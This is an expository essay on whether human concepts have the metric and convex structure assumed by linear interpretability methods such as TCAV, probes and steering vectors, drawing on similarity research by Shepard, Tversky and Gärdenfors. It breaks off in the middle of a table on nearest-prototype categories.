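# Do human concepts have the geometric structure that linear explanations presuppose?

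## What a linear explanation assumes about human concepts

A linear explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the model's internal state in human terms, such as "striped", "dangerous" or "honest", by applying a linear map to the numbers inside the model. Researchers have used such explanations to find which visual features an image classifier relies on, and to look for truthfulness, sentiment or political leaning in language models. Anyone with access to the model can record the numbers that the map takes as input. The outputs are human concepts, and the method assumes that these form a space that a linear map can map into. How much structure this assumes depends on what the explanation is for.

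### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations. For a single picture, the last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations, or about 100,000. A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. This space is called the layer's activation space.

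A direction in this space is an arrow of length one. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, its activation is (2, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "dangerous". The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so the input scores 2.0 on danger. A linear map projects an activation onto several directions at once. Each row of its matrix is a direction and yields one coordinate. If a second row, (0.8, −0.6), stands for "large", the same activation scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0 on size, so the map sends it to the point (2.0, 1.0) in a space whose axes are danger and size. "Linear" means only that doubling an activation doubles its scores and adding two activations adds their scores.

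"Concept" has no settled definition. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which searches for new ideas inside the chess program AlphaZero, notes uses ranging from a human-understandable feature to an abstract idea, and settles on "a unit of knowledge". In practice, a concept is usually whatever lets a person separate cases that have some property from cases that lack it. Many concepts also have a prototype, a most representative member or point. For most people, a robin is closer to the prototype of a bird than a penguin is. A direction has no such point, because however far an activation lies along "dangerous", another can lie farther. A projection therefore ranks extreme cases above typical ones. For chess concepts that a single position can show, Schut and colleagues used the 2.5% of positions with the highest projections as prototypes.

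The usual way to find a concept direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a concept label from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures a layer without altering the model. Their probes on ResNet-50 classified pictures by category, with an error rate of 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, so the error falls because the network rearranges the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A simpler method finds the direction by subtracting averages, without training a classifier. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the direction for "valid" is the mean activation over arguments the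 model labels valid minus the mean over those it labels invalid.

Researchers can also add such a vector to a model's activations during a run to change the output, which is called steering. Reading and steering both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions in activation space, but they test different things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a linear probe can decode a feature from whether the model uses that feature to produce its output, and probing tests only the first.

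Probes and steering vectors also differ mathematically, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we stretch the first axis of the toy layer tenfold, so that the activation (2, 1) becomes (20, 1). To keep giving a score of 2.0, the probe must change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.06, 0.8). The steering vector (0.6, 0.8) stretches with the axis and becomes (6, 0.8). The two vectors were identical before the stretch but now point in quite different directions. Treating them as one "concept direction" therefore presupposes a fixed way of measuring lengths and angles in activation space.

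### The two vector spaces of TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) state the assumption about human concepts most explicitly, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They describe the state of a model as a point in a vector space E_m, whose axes correspond to data such as input features and activations. Humans, they write, "work in a different vector space", E_h, whose basis vectors are implicit and correspond to an unknown set of human-interpretable concepts. An interpretation is then a function g from E_m to E_h, which they call a linear interpretability when g is linear. They do not expect g to be perfect, or to cover every human concept.

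Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), builds a piece of g for one concept at a time. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The arrow perpendicular to the hyperplane, called its normal, is the concept direction, v. In some tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.

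The next step connects the concept to the network's output. Write h(a) for the score that the remaining layers give to "zebra" when the activation is a. The directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

measures how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny step towards "striped". If the gradient ∇h at the toy activation (2, 1) is (1, −0.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a little more stripe makes "zebra" a little more likely. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If that holds for 80 pictures out of 100, the score is 0.8, whether the individual values of S are large or small.

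A random set of pictures also yields a normal vector, and hence a "concept". Kim and colleagues filter out such accidents by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and testing whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. By this test, "striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines in two widely used networks. In a model that grades an eye disease, the score for one kind of lesion was high at the mild grade, although doctors associate that lesion with the next grade up. The model did often grade mild cases too severely.

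In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found the safeguard too weak. Concepts that should be irrelevant, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, tested as significant every time. On single images, TCAV's sensitivities showed no correlation with the change in the model's prediction when the researchers altered the image's contrast. This is a serious problem for TCAV as a tool, but it concerns the link between a direction and the model's output, and would arise whatever the shape of E_h.

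### A human space that nobody measured

Kim and colleagues define the concepts of E_h by sets of examples. People contribute nothing else to E_h, apart from one doctor's comments on the eye model. Nobody asked viewers how alike stripes and dots look, whether "curly" has an opposite, or whether anything lies between a corgi and a husky. The paper's experiment with 50 people tested how well they could read saliency maps, a rival kind of explanation that highlights important pixels. TCAV also uses none of cognitive science's candidates for a human space, such as Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, in which concepts are regions and distance represents dissimilarity. The coordinates that g produces come from the model's activations, and there is no separate measurement of E_h to check them against.

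E_h seems to be only a figure of speech in the zebra result, because whether a classifier responds to stripes doesn't depend on the geometry of human concepts. That geometry starts to matter when someone reads several coordinates together as showing where the model's state lies among human concepts.

Kim's later work with other colleagues also studies human concepts only indirectly. Schut and colleagues distinguish what humans represent, H, from what the machine represents, M. To estimate H, they ran 17,184 positions from human games through AlphaZero and counted the independent dimensions of the resulting activations. At one late layer they found 7,857, against 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's own games, but both figures describe AlphaZero's representations. Four top grandmasters later studied prototype positions for the new concepts and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Their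 improvement is good evidence that people can learn the concepts, but it gives no evidence about how a grandmaster's concepts are arranged.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share will differ on careful inspection. They recommend new words for machine concepts so that nobody assumes a match. Their H and M are overlapping sets, which have members but no distances or directions, so this picture assumes much less than E_h does.

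Other papers use the same vocabulary differently. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, uses "concept space" for a coherent group of concepts, such as the Big Five personality traits, and explicitly says the term has no geometric meaning. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), each concept is a space with its own shape, such as a line for time and a cylinder or a cube for colour. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) complains that most work on interpretable representations neglects the human side, which seems fair. It proposes a mathematical model of the human observer, but human concepts would still need to be measured.

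### Three claims of different strength

When people describe a linear map into human concept space, they may be making any of at least three claims, each stronger than the one before. The readout claim is that projecting activations onto one direction gives a score for one concept. The relation claim adds that the linear map preserves distances, order and differences among several human concepts. The whole-space claim is that one fixed linear map works for all human concepts, contexts and people.

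| Structure in human concepts | What people would have to do | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Sort examples into those that fall under a concept and those that do not | Readout |
| Order of similarity | Judge consistently that A is more like B than like C | Relation |
| Distance | Give dissimilarities that behave like lengths: equal in both directions, and never longer than a detour through a third thing | Relation |
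| Betweenness | Agree on which things lie between which others | Relation |
| Directions | Recognise the step from A to B as the same step as from C to D | Relation |
| One fixed linear space | Keep all of this constant across every concept, context and person | Whole-space |

A probe for a single concept needs only the readout claim, because it is trained only on activations labeled for that concept. Probes for "striped" and "honest" would work just as well if the two concepts were unrelated. People must more or less agree on the labels. If a user reads the score as a degree, so that 2.0 means more dangerous than 1.0, the human concept of danger must also have ordered degrees.

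Because the readout claim requires so little, a probe's success is weak evidence about geometry. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on ResNet-50, using 50 pictures that contained each concept and 50 that did not. Every concept was perfectly separable on the training pictures, but in a space of 99 dimensions or more, a hyperplane can divide 100 points in general position in any way. They then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the target concept, using as positive cases the pictures that the first probes had wrongly accepted. On new pictures, the second set was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first set and 50% for guessing. Much of what an ordinary probe detects is evidently what tends to appear alongside the concept.

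A linear probe can succeed even when a network's activations don't have a linear geometry. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated this by feeding two known quantities through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. They then ran the prediction in reverse, from the quantities to the activations. The quantities linearly accounted for about 20% of the variation in activations in the random network, and over 99% in a network trained under a strong penalty on large weights. The probe gave the same result for both networks, although the random network's activations lay on a curved surface and the trained network's on a flat plane.

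The relation claim does not follow from any number of successful readouts. In the toy map, with rows (0.6, 0.8) for danger and (0.8, −0.6) for size, suppose three inputs A, B and C have activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1.5). The map sends them to (2.0, 1.0), (2.2, −0.4) and (3.0, 1.5). A is 1.41 from B and 1.12 from C, so it resembles C more. Halving the second row leaves the danger scores unchanged, and every yes-or-no judgment about size stays the same if the threshold is also halved. But A is then 0.73 from B and 1.03 from C, so it resembles B more. Both maps fit the danger and size labels equally well, but people's similarity judgments could distinguish between them if those judgments are consistent enough to fit any map.

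Yao and colleagues set out which geometric relations survive different changes of coordinates. An invertible affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift, keeps points on a line in line, midpoints in the middle, and equal steps along a line equal. It preserves angles only if it does no more than rotate, reflect, shift and rescale everything by one factor, and it preserves distances only if it does not rescale either. An analyst can therefore adjust a linear map until its distances better match human judgments, but cannot use it to bend a straight line. If the activation for one thing lies exactly halfway between two others and people place that thing nowhere near the middle, no linear map will fix the mismatch.

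This also bears on a common kind of evidence, the cosine between two concept directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that in the language model Qwen3-8B the direction from coldness to warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with the direction from indifference to empathy, and of 0.850 with the one from harm to care. The order looks sensible, but a cosine can depend on the coordinates in which a model happens to compute. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible affine map. Every linear probe on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other that gives the same scores, but angles and distances may differ. Even if a cosine did not depend on the coordinates, we would need data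 on how similar people consider warmth and empathy to be before using it to draw conclusions about human concepts.

The whole-space claim uses "vector space" literally. In a vector space, one can add any two elements and multiply any element by any number. There is also a zero, and every element has a negative. It is not obvious what twice "striped" or the negative of "mother" would be. The map must also stay fixed, and TCAV gives some reason to doubt that it does. To compare related concepts, Kim and colleagues replace the random pictures with pictures of the rival concepts, so that the classifier separates stripes from dots and meshes. This gives a new direction for "striped", which depends on what the analyst contrasts it with.

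Evidence from image models shows that a concept can have a consistent direction within one kind of picture without keeping it across others. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 models to see whether the step from two to three has the same direction in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. They found a consistent direction within each kind of picture in every model. Across kinds, the direction carried over at better than chance level in 46.9% of cases, and in only 18.3% for the step from dry to wet. Models with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to share them across kinds, so the fragmentation may shrink as models improve. People see at once that three fingers and the digit 3 have something in common, but only experiments on people can settle whether the step from two to three is the same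 in human concept space for fingers as for digits.

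## Whether judged similarity behaves like distance

Since the 1950s, psychologists have used people's judgments of how alike things are to make maps on which similar things lie close together. If a linear transformation of a model's activations is supposed to preserve distances among human concepts, these maps are the obvious comparison. But the comparison only makes sense if judged dissimilarity behaves like distance. It often roughly does, but the exceptions are systematic.

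### Drawing a map from judgments

The standard technique is multidimensional scaling. A researcher estimates how dissimilar each pair of items is, for instance from ratings or from how often people mistake one for the other, and then looks for points whose distances match these numbers.

Take three items with dissimilarities AB = 2, BC = 2 and AC = 4. The classical method squares these numbers and converts them into scalar products, which are the sums one gets by multiplying the matching coordinates of two points:

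b(i, j) = −½ [d(i, j)² − mean of row i − mean of row j + overall mean]

The means are those of the squared dissimilarities. In this example, A·A = 4, A·B = 0, A·C = −4 and B·B = 0. The researcher then computes the eigenvectors of this table, which are the axes of the map, and keeps those that account for most of the variation. Here one axis is enough, with A at −2, B at 0 and C at 2. Finally, the researcher compares the distances on the map with the original numbers, which match exactly in this example.

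If AC is 6 instead, the direct route from A to C is longer than the detour through B. The formula then gives B·B = −2.2. A squared length cannot be negative, so no arrangement of points fits exactly. In practice the software drops the negative part and draws a map anyway. Other versions of the method use only the rank order of the dissimilarities, and also return a best-fitting map for any data. Getting a map is therefore no evidence that similarity behaves like distance. The relevant tests are how well the map fits and whether it predicts anything else.

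One regularity supports the maps. The tendency of people and animals to extend a response from one stimulus to another falls almost exponentially with the distance between the stimuli on the map, as Shepard and Kannappan (1990) describe in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Roger Shepard proposed this law. In its simplest form, similarity is s = e^(−d), where d is distance, so similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2.

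Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces*, found the same kind of curve in reasoning. Rating all pairs of 20 mammals would have taken 190 judgments, so they had people arrange the names on a screen, with similar animals close together. They then asked, for example, how strongly it follows from cats having "property M4" that zebras have it too. Averaged over 58 participants, the answer was about 80 × e^(−2.65x) per cent, where x is the distance in the person's own arrangement and the screen is one unit wide. That is 61% at a distance of 0.1 and 21% at 0.5. The arrangements therefore predict people's inferences as well as recording their similarity judgments. But positions on a flat screen obey the laws of distance whatever the person thinks, so the method could not have revealed a violation. Shepard's law also assumes a space. Tenenbaum and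 Griffiths (2001) point out in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* that his original formulation applied only to stimuli that can be represented as points in a continuous metric space.

### Straight lines and city blocks

Suppose two colour patches differ by 1 in lightness and by 1 in saturation. The Euclidean rule gives the straight-line distance between them, √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The city-block rule adds the two differences and gives 2. Which rule fits people's similarity judgements depends on whether the dimensions are integral or separable. Dimensions are integral if people perceive them as a whole, like the lightness and saturation of one patch. They are separable if people can easily attend to each alone, like the size of a circle and the tilt of a line inside it.

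Hyman and Well (1968), in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, had eight people place cards nearer to or farther from a standard card according to similarity. They scored the results on an index that is 0 for a perfectly Euclidean judge and 4.0 for a perfect city-block judge. The median was 0.9 for single colour patches and 3.9 for circles with a radius drawn in. When each card instead had two colour patches, the left varying only in lightness and the right only in saturation, the index rose to 4.0. A second experiment, designed to stop people from counting steps, gave a smaller gap in the same direction.

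Many real things mix integral and separable dimensions. *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* reports that, for such mixtures, computing a distance within each group of dimensions and adding the results works better than applying any single rule from the family that includes the Euclidean and city-block rules.

The difference matters for a linear map because city-block distance depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the step (1, 1) into (1.41, 0). Its Euclidean length stays at 1.41, but its city-block length falls from 2 to 1.41. To match human distances between things with separable qualities, an analyst must therefore find the axes that people use. A single map of all human concepts would also need different distance rules in different places.

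### Tversky's evidence against the axioms

Whatever the rule, a distance δ has to satisfy three axioms:

- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0.
- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c).

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned all of the metric axioms. Minimality implies that everything is equally similar to itself. But people recognise some identical pairs as "same" more reliably than others, and in some recognition experiments they identify an item as another item more often than as itself.

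Tversky's best-known experiments test whether judged similarity is symmetric, as distance is. In one, 66 of 69 Israeli students preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20, with each group seeing the countries in the opposite order. *Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) reports an average rating of about 14.2 for the similarity of North Korea to China and 13.1 for that of China to North Korea. Across all pairs, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round, but only by 0.42 points on average. The difference was statistically reliable, though a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, showed the opposite pattern.

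The asymmetry also appears in perceptual errors, not only in how people talk. Tversky and Yoav Cohen briefly flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen and asked 32 people whether the two letters were the same. One letter, known in advance, served as the standard. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of cases when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, as E contains those of F, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained all the strokes of the standard. Older data on Morse code show a similar pattern. Of 555 pairs of signals of different length, 336 were confused more often when the shorter signal came first, and 181 when the longer came first. The Morse data are weaker evidence, because Tversky had no independent reason to treat the first signal as the one that people compare with the other, and inferred it from the direction of the result.

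He still thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts, and expected it to hold when the question has no direction, as in "how similar are a and b to each other?"

A different experiment is harder to reconcile with distance, even though its questions had no direction. Tversky and Gati showed students two pairs of countries at a time. One group of 30 chose the more similar pair, and another group of 30 chose the more different pair. Given West and East Germany alongside Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the Germanies as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose them as more different. If difference were the reverse of similarity, the two percentages would add up to 100. Their sum averaged 113.5 over 20 such sets. Still, when other students rated similarity and difference on ordinary scales, the ratings correlated at −0.98, so distance is a good approximation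 for many purposes.

### Features as coordinates

Tversky's alternative was to describe things by sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, his contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A ∩ B are the features that both have, A − B those that only a has, and f measures how salient a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Someone who judges how similar a is to b attends mostly to a, which makes α larger than β. A toy train therefore resembles a real train more than a real train resembles a toy: the toy has few features that the real train lacks, whereas the real train has many of its own. And if people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, two well-known countries can be both more similar and more different than two obscure ones.

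The model has some direct support. Tversky asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and compared the lists with similarity ratings from 48 other people. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had.

Tversky presented feature sets as an alternative to geometry, but one can write them as vectors. Take the block letters E, F and I, and let the features be the vertical, top, middle and bottom strokes. Then E = (1, 1, 1, 1), F = (1, 1, 1, 0) and I = (1, 0, 0, 0). Let every stroke count equally, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8, and that of E to F is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.2. In vector notation the same model reads

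S(a, b) = −|a − b|² + 0.2|a|² + 0.8|b|²

The first term counts the strokes that only one of the letters has: 1 for E and F, 2 for F and I, and 3 for E and I. These numbers satisfy all three axioms. The other two terms count the strokes of each letter, and the whole asymmetry comes from them. Other weights change the coefficients but not the form of the equation, provided that the salience of several features is the sum of their separate saliences. (Strokes are only a toy description. Tversky himself warned that the features of a shape should include global properties such as symmetry.)

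So asymmetric similarity is compatible with a vector space if the rule for comparing two vectors includes a term for how prominent each item is. Linear probes, one for each feature, could supply the coordinates. But the letters occupy only a few corners of this space, and the model doesn't define half of F or twice E.

The psychologist Carol Krumhansl had defended geometry in much the same way in 1978. She proposed that the dissimilarity of x and y is

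d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

where d is an ordinary distance and D measures how crowded the space is around an item. The idea is that people make finer distinctions in crowded regions. If α and β differ, so do the dissimilarities in the two directions, and an item in a crowded region is less similar to itself. Krumhansl supported this by reanalysing older data, including the Morse signals.

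Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, objected that crowding in such data goes together with typicality and other properties, so he varied crowding directly. In one experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. Some saw a set with three near-copies of one ellipse added, and the rest saw a set with near-copies of another. Crowding should have made the copied ellipse seem less similar to the others, but the difference was small and in the opposite direction. None of his three rating experiments or two same-or-different experiments showed an effect of density. An effect appeared only when people had to name what they saw, which Corter attributed to how they choose among possible answers. Density therefore looks like the wrong term to add, though these results don't count against adding a term for prominence.

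### Why the triangle inequality is hard to test

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality, which goes back to William James, is that Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba resembles Russia because of their politics (in 1977), but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Suppose someone rates these dissimilarities as 2, 3 and 9. Since 2 + 3 is less than 9, the ratings seem to violate the inequality. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add 5 to every rating without changing their order or the differences between them. The ratings become 7, 8 and 14, and the inequality holds. As Corter notes, adding a large enough constant always makes the triangle inequality hold, so ratings of this kind cannot refute it on their own, though the constant required may be implausibly large.

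Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, tested the triangle inequality together with segmental additivity, the assumption that the distances PQ and QR add up to PR when Q lies on the straight line between P and R. For example, drawings of plants might differ in pot height and leaf length, with P at (0, 0), Q at (1, 1), R at (2, 2), and S at (2, 0), so that S has the pot of R and the leaves of P. Additivity gives PR = PQ + QR, and the triangle inequality gives PR ≤ PS + SR, so PQ + QR ≤ PS + SR. If both assumptions hold, people cannot judge P more similar to S than to Q and also judge R more similar to S than to Q. This prediction concerns only the order of the judgments, so adding a constant to every distance doesn't affect it.

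Tversky and Gati expected that things which differ on two separable dimensions would seem more dissimilar than the two assumptions together allow. They found this with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, using similarity ratings, classification, inferences and recognition errors. The effect was larger when people could easily see the dimensions as separate. In the plant example, the city-block rule makes all four steps equal to 2, which is the limit for any distance with additive segments. People's responses exceeded that limit, so switching from Euclidean to city-block distance does not solve the problem.

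Distances derived from similarity can satisfy the triangle inequality if they need not be additive. *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) derives from Shepard's law a distance that has an upper limit and no segments along which distances add up. One example is √(2 − 2s), where s = e^(−x) and x is the distance on the original scale. Items one unit apart on that scale are then 1.12 apart, and items two units apart are 1.32 apart, far less than twice as much. Equally spaced items therefore no longer lie on a straight line. If human concepts have this geometry, a linear map from a straight line of activations cannot reproduce it.

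In *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, Gati and Tversky (1982) found further problems for dimensional models in the similarity judgments of 244 students. These models assume that how much two things differ on one attribute depends only on the gap between their values, and that differences on several attributes add up. But the levels of qualitative attributes were curved relative to those of quantitative ones, and a quantitative difference made a qualitative difference count for more. The students also judged two figures to be more similar after the same feature was added to both. This is hard to reconcile with any distance that depends only on the difference between two vectors, because adding the same vector to both leaves their difference unchanged. The contrast model predicts the result because both figures share the new feature. Cosine similarity predicts it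 too. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. Comparing activations by cosine rather than distance would at least avoid this mismatch.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, found another way to make the triangle inequality testable, by assuming Shepard's law. If s = e^(−d), then distances that add correspond to similarities that multiply, and the inequality becomes

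s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C)

The researchers rescaled ratings from 1 to 9 so that 1 became 0 and 9 became 1. If someone rates razor and knife a 7, and knife and fork a 7, both similarities are 0.75. The rule requires the similarity of razor and fork to be at least their product, 0.56, or a rating of 5.5. For these three items, 59% of participants broke the rule, and 41% did so for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Random ratings would break it 25% of the time. Violations were significantly more common than that for 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things. Roughly 190 people rated each list.

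This shows that violations occur, but not that they are common, since the researchers picked sets they expected to produce them. When they left out ratings that made a violation impossible, the number for countries fell to 3 of 19, which was no longer clearly more than chance. The test also depends on the exact form of Shepard's law. The rescaling treats a rating of 1 as zero similarity, which under that law means an infinite distance, so a violation is counted whenever the other two pairs both have any positive similarity. Replacing the exponential with a bell-shaped curve would allow some of the patterns that the exponential forbids.

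Yearsley and colleagues prefer a vector model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. Each concept is a line or a larger subspace, and similarity is the squared length left after projecting a vector for the person's state of mind onto one concept and then onto the other. Suppose Cuba, Jamaica and Russia are lines, with Cuba at 45 degrees to each of the other two, which are perpendicular. If the state of mind starts out along the first concept in each comparison, Cuba's similarity to each of the others is 0.5, and the similarity between Jamaica and Russia is 0. Because 0 is less than 0.5 × 0.5, these similarities violate the triangle inequality if distance is the negative logarithm of similarity. The angles satisfy it, since 45 + 45 = 90. Whether a set of judgments violates the inequality therefore depends partly on how we convert similarity into distance. The model also allows asymmetry,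 because the order of projection can matter. Its weakness is that nobody yet knows how to determine how many dimensions each concept should have.

### Tests that use only the order of judgments

Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, avoid that conversion. They ask participants which of two items is more similar to a reference item, and assume only that people more often choose the nearer one. Four people judged textures, two of these also judged faces, and three others judged the brightness of grey disks. Each set of textures or faces yielded 28,000 comparisons per person.

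If distance is symmetric, there can be no loops in which x is closer to y than to z, y is closer to z than to x, and z is closer to x than to y. The judgments in all three experiments were almost entirely free of such loops. For comparisons of this kind, any order that fits a symmetric distance also fits one that obeys the triangle inequality.

This does not contradict Tversky, because the test cannot detect the kind of asymmetry he described. Suppose dissimilarity is a symmetric distance plus a term for each item, as in Krumhansl's formula and the vector form of the contrast model. Adding up the three comparisons in a loop then puts the same distances and terms on both sides, so a loop can never arise. The new data therefore do not show whether people's judgments contain such terms.

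Victor and colleagues also tested whether the judgments fit a tree, in which the distance between two items is the length of the path along the branches. A straight line is the simplest tree. Brightness judgments fit a line well when all the disks had the same surround, but less well for some people when black and white surrounds were mixed. The faces together did not form a strict hierarchy, although those within each age group were compatible with one. These are small studies of things people see, and they provide little evidence about words or values.

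For more conceptual categories, Victor and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of which items are each other's nearest neighbours. On a plane, barring ties, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, whereas a tree has no such limit. The analysis supported trees over low-dimensional spaces for furniture and musical instruments, but not for lights, shapes or tones. A tree can still be represented in a vector space by giving each branch its own coordinate, as was done with each stroke of the letters, so that path lengths become city-block distances. But this may take many dimensions, and a two-dimensional map of the same concepts would distort those distances.

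### What this means for the three claims

None of this contradicts the readout claim, because the violations concern comparisons between items. Probes for "Caribbean" and "communist" can both score Cuba correctly, no matter how similar people judge Jamaica and Russia to be.

The relation claim faces more serious problems. Asymmetry is the easier one to fix, because an analyst can ask how similar two things are to each other, rather than how similar one is to the other, or add a prominence term to the distances. A fixed term will not always be enough, since Tversky also found that the similarity of two countries changes with the other countries in the set, and judgments of analogies are asymmetric as well. The results on separable attributes are more damaging. People judge items that differ in two respects to be more dissimilar than the separate differences allow, and a prominence term does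 not generally explain why. To account for this, the analyst needs either a distance without straight, additive segments or a comparison rule that is not a distance.

The main difficulty for the whole-space claim is that no single rule fits all similarity judgements. One linear map might still supply coordinates for colours, countries and furniture, but people would not compare those coordinates in the same way for each.

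## Whether categories are convex regions

Similarity judgments compare one thing with another, but most human concepts cover many things. "Red" applies to a range of colours, and "bird" to both robins and penguins. If the points of human concept space stand for individual things, a concept must be a set of points, and the shape of that set limits what a linear map can do with it. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that these sets are convex, meaning that each set contains every point between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring or a crescent is not.

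### Dimensions, domains and regions

In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) summarises the theory he had set out in two earlier books. Its basic elements are quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, pitch or brightness. Integral dimensions, like the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, together form a domain. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains and a distance function.

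Gärdenfors defines a property as a convex region of a single domain, and he holds that basic adjectives express properties. His view predicts that no language has a basic colour word meaning "green or orange", since the two regions do not touch, or an adjective meaning "long and hot", which would involve two domains.

Most nouns express what he calls concepts, which combine convex regions from several domains. Children who learn "dog" learn about the shape, size, sound, smell, colour and texture of dogs. Each domain also has a salience weight, which reflects how much attention people give it and is used in the distance function. For dogs, shape has more weight than smell. "Roe" and "caviar" both denote fish eggs, but biology has more weight in the concept of roe and food has more weight in the concept of caviar.

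Gärdenfors wants to explain how children learn words so fast, at nine or ten a day by his estimate. If a child averages the few examples of each word, treats the average as the prototype, and assigns every new thing to the nearest prototype, then a handful of examples is enough to divide up the whole space. This also explains why people find some members of a category more typical than others, since some lie closer to the prototype.

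### From prototypes to half-spaces

Under the Euclidean distance rule, the nearest prototype always produces convex categories. Let p be the prototype of one category, q the prototype of a rival, and x the thing to be classified. Then x belongs with p rather than q if

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|²

Multiplying out gives |x|² on both sides. These terms cancel, which leaves

2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|²

The left side depends only on how far x lies in the direction from p to q, and the right side is a fixed number. The points that satisfy the condition therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The category consists of the points that satisfy the condition for every rival, so it is the overlap of several half-spaces. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any overlap of convex sets.

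Suppose three categories have prototypes at 1, 4 and 9 on a line, and each point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. A point x is at least as close to 4 as to 9 when 2x × 5 ≤ 81 − 16, so x ≤ 6.5, and at least as close to 4 as to 1 when x ≥ 2.5. The middle category therefore runs from 2.5 to 6.5, much as "lukewarm" covers a range of temperatures between "cold" and "hot". No single threshold isolates it, because "above 2.5" also includes everything hot and "below 6.5" also includes everything cold.

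A concept direction has the same limitation, because the projection keeps increasing past the far edge of the category. Rewriting the nearest-prototype rule as a comparison of linear scores shows this. The rule assigns x to the category whose prototype p gives the highest value of 2x·p − |p|².

| x | Score for prototype 1 | Score for prototype 4 | Score for prototype 9 | Category of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
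| 2 | 3 | 0 | −45 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 | −9 | 4 |
| 6 | 11 | 32 | 27 | 4 |
| 8 | 15 | 48 | 63 | 9 |

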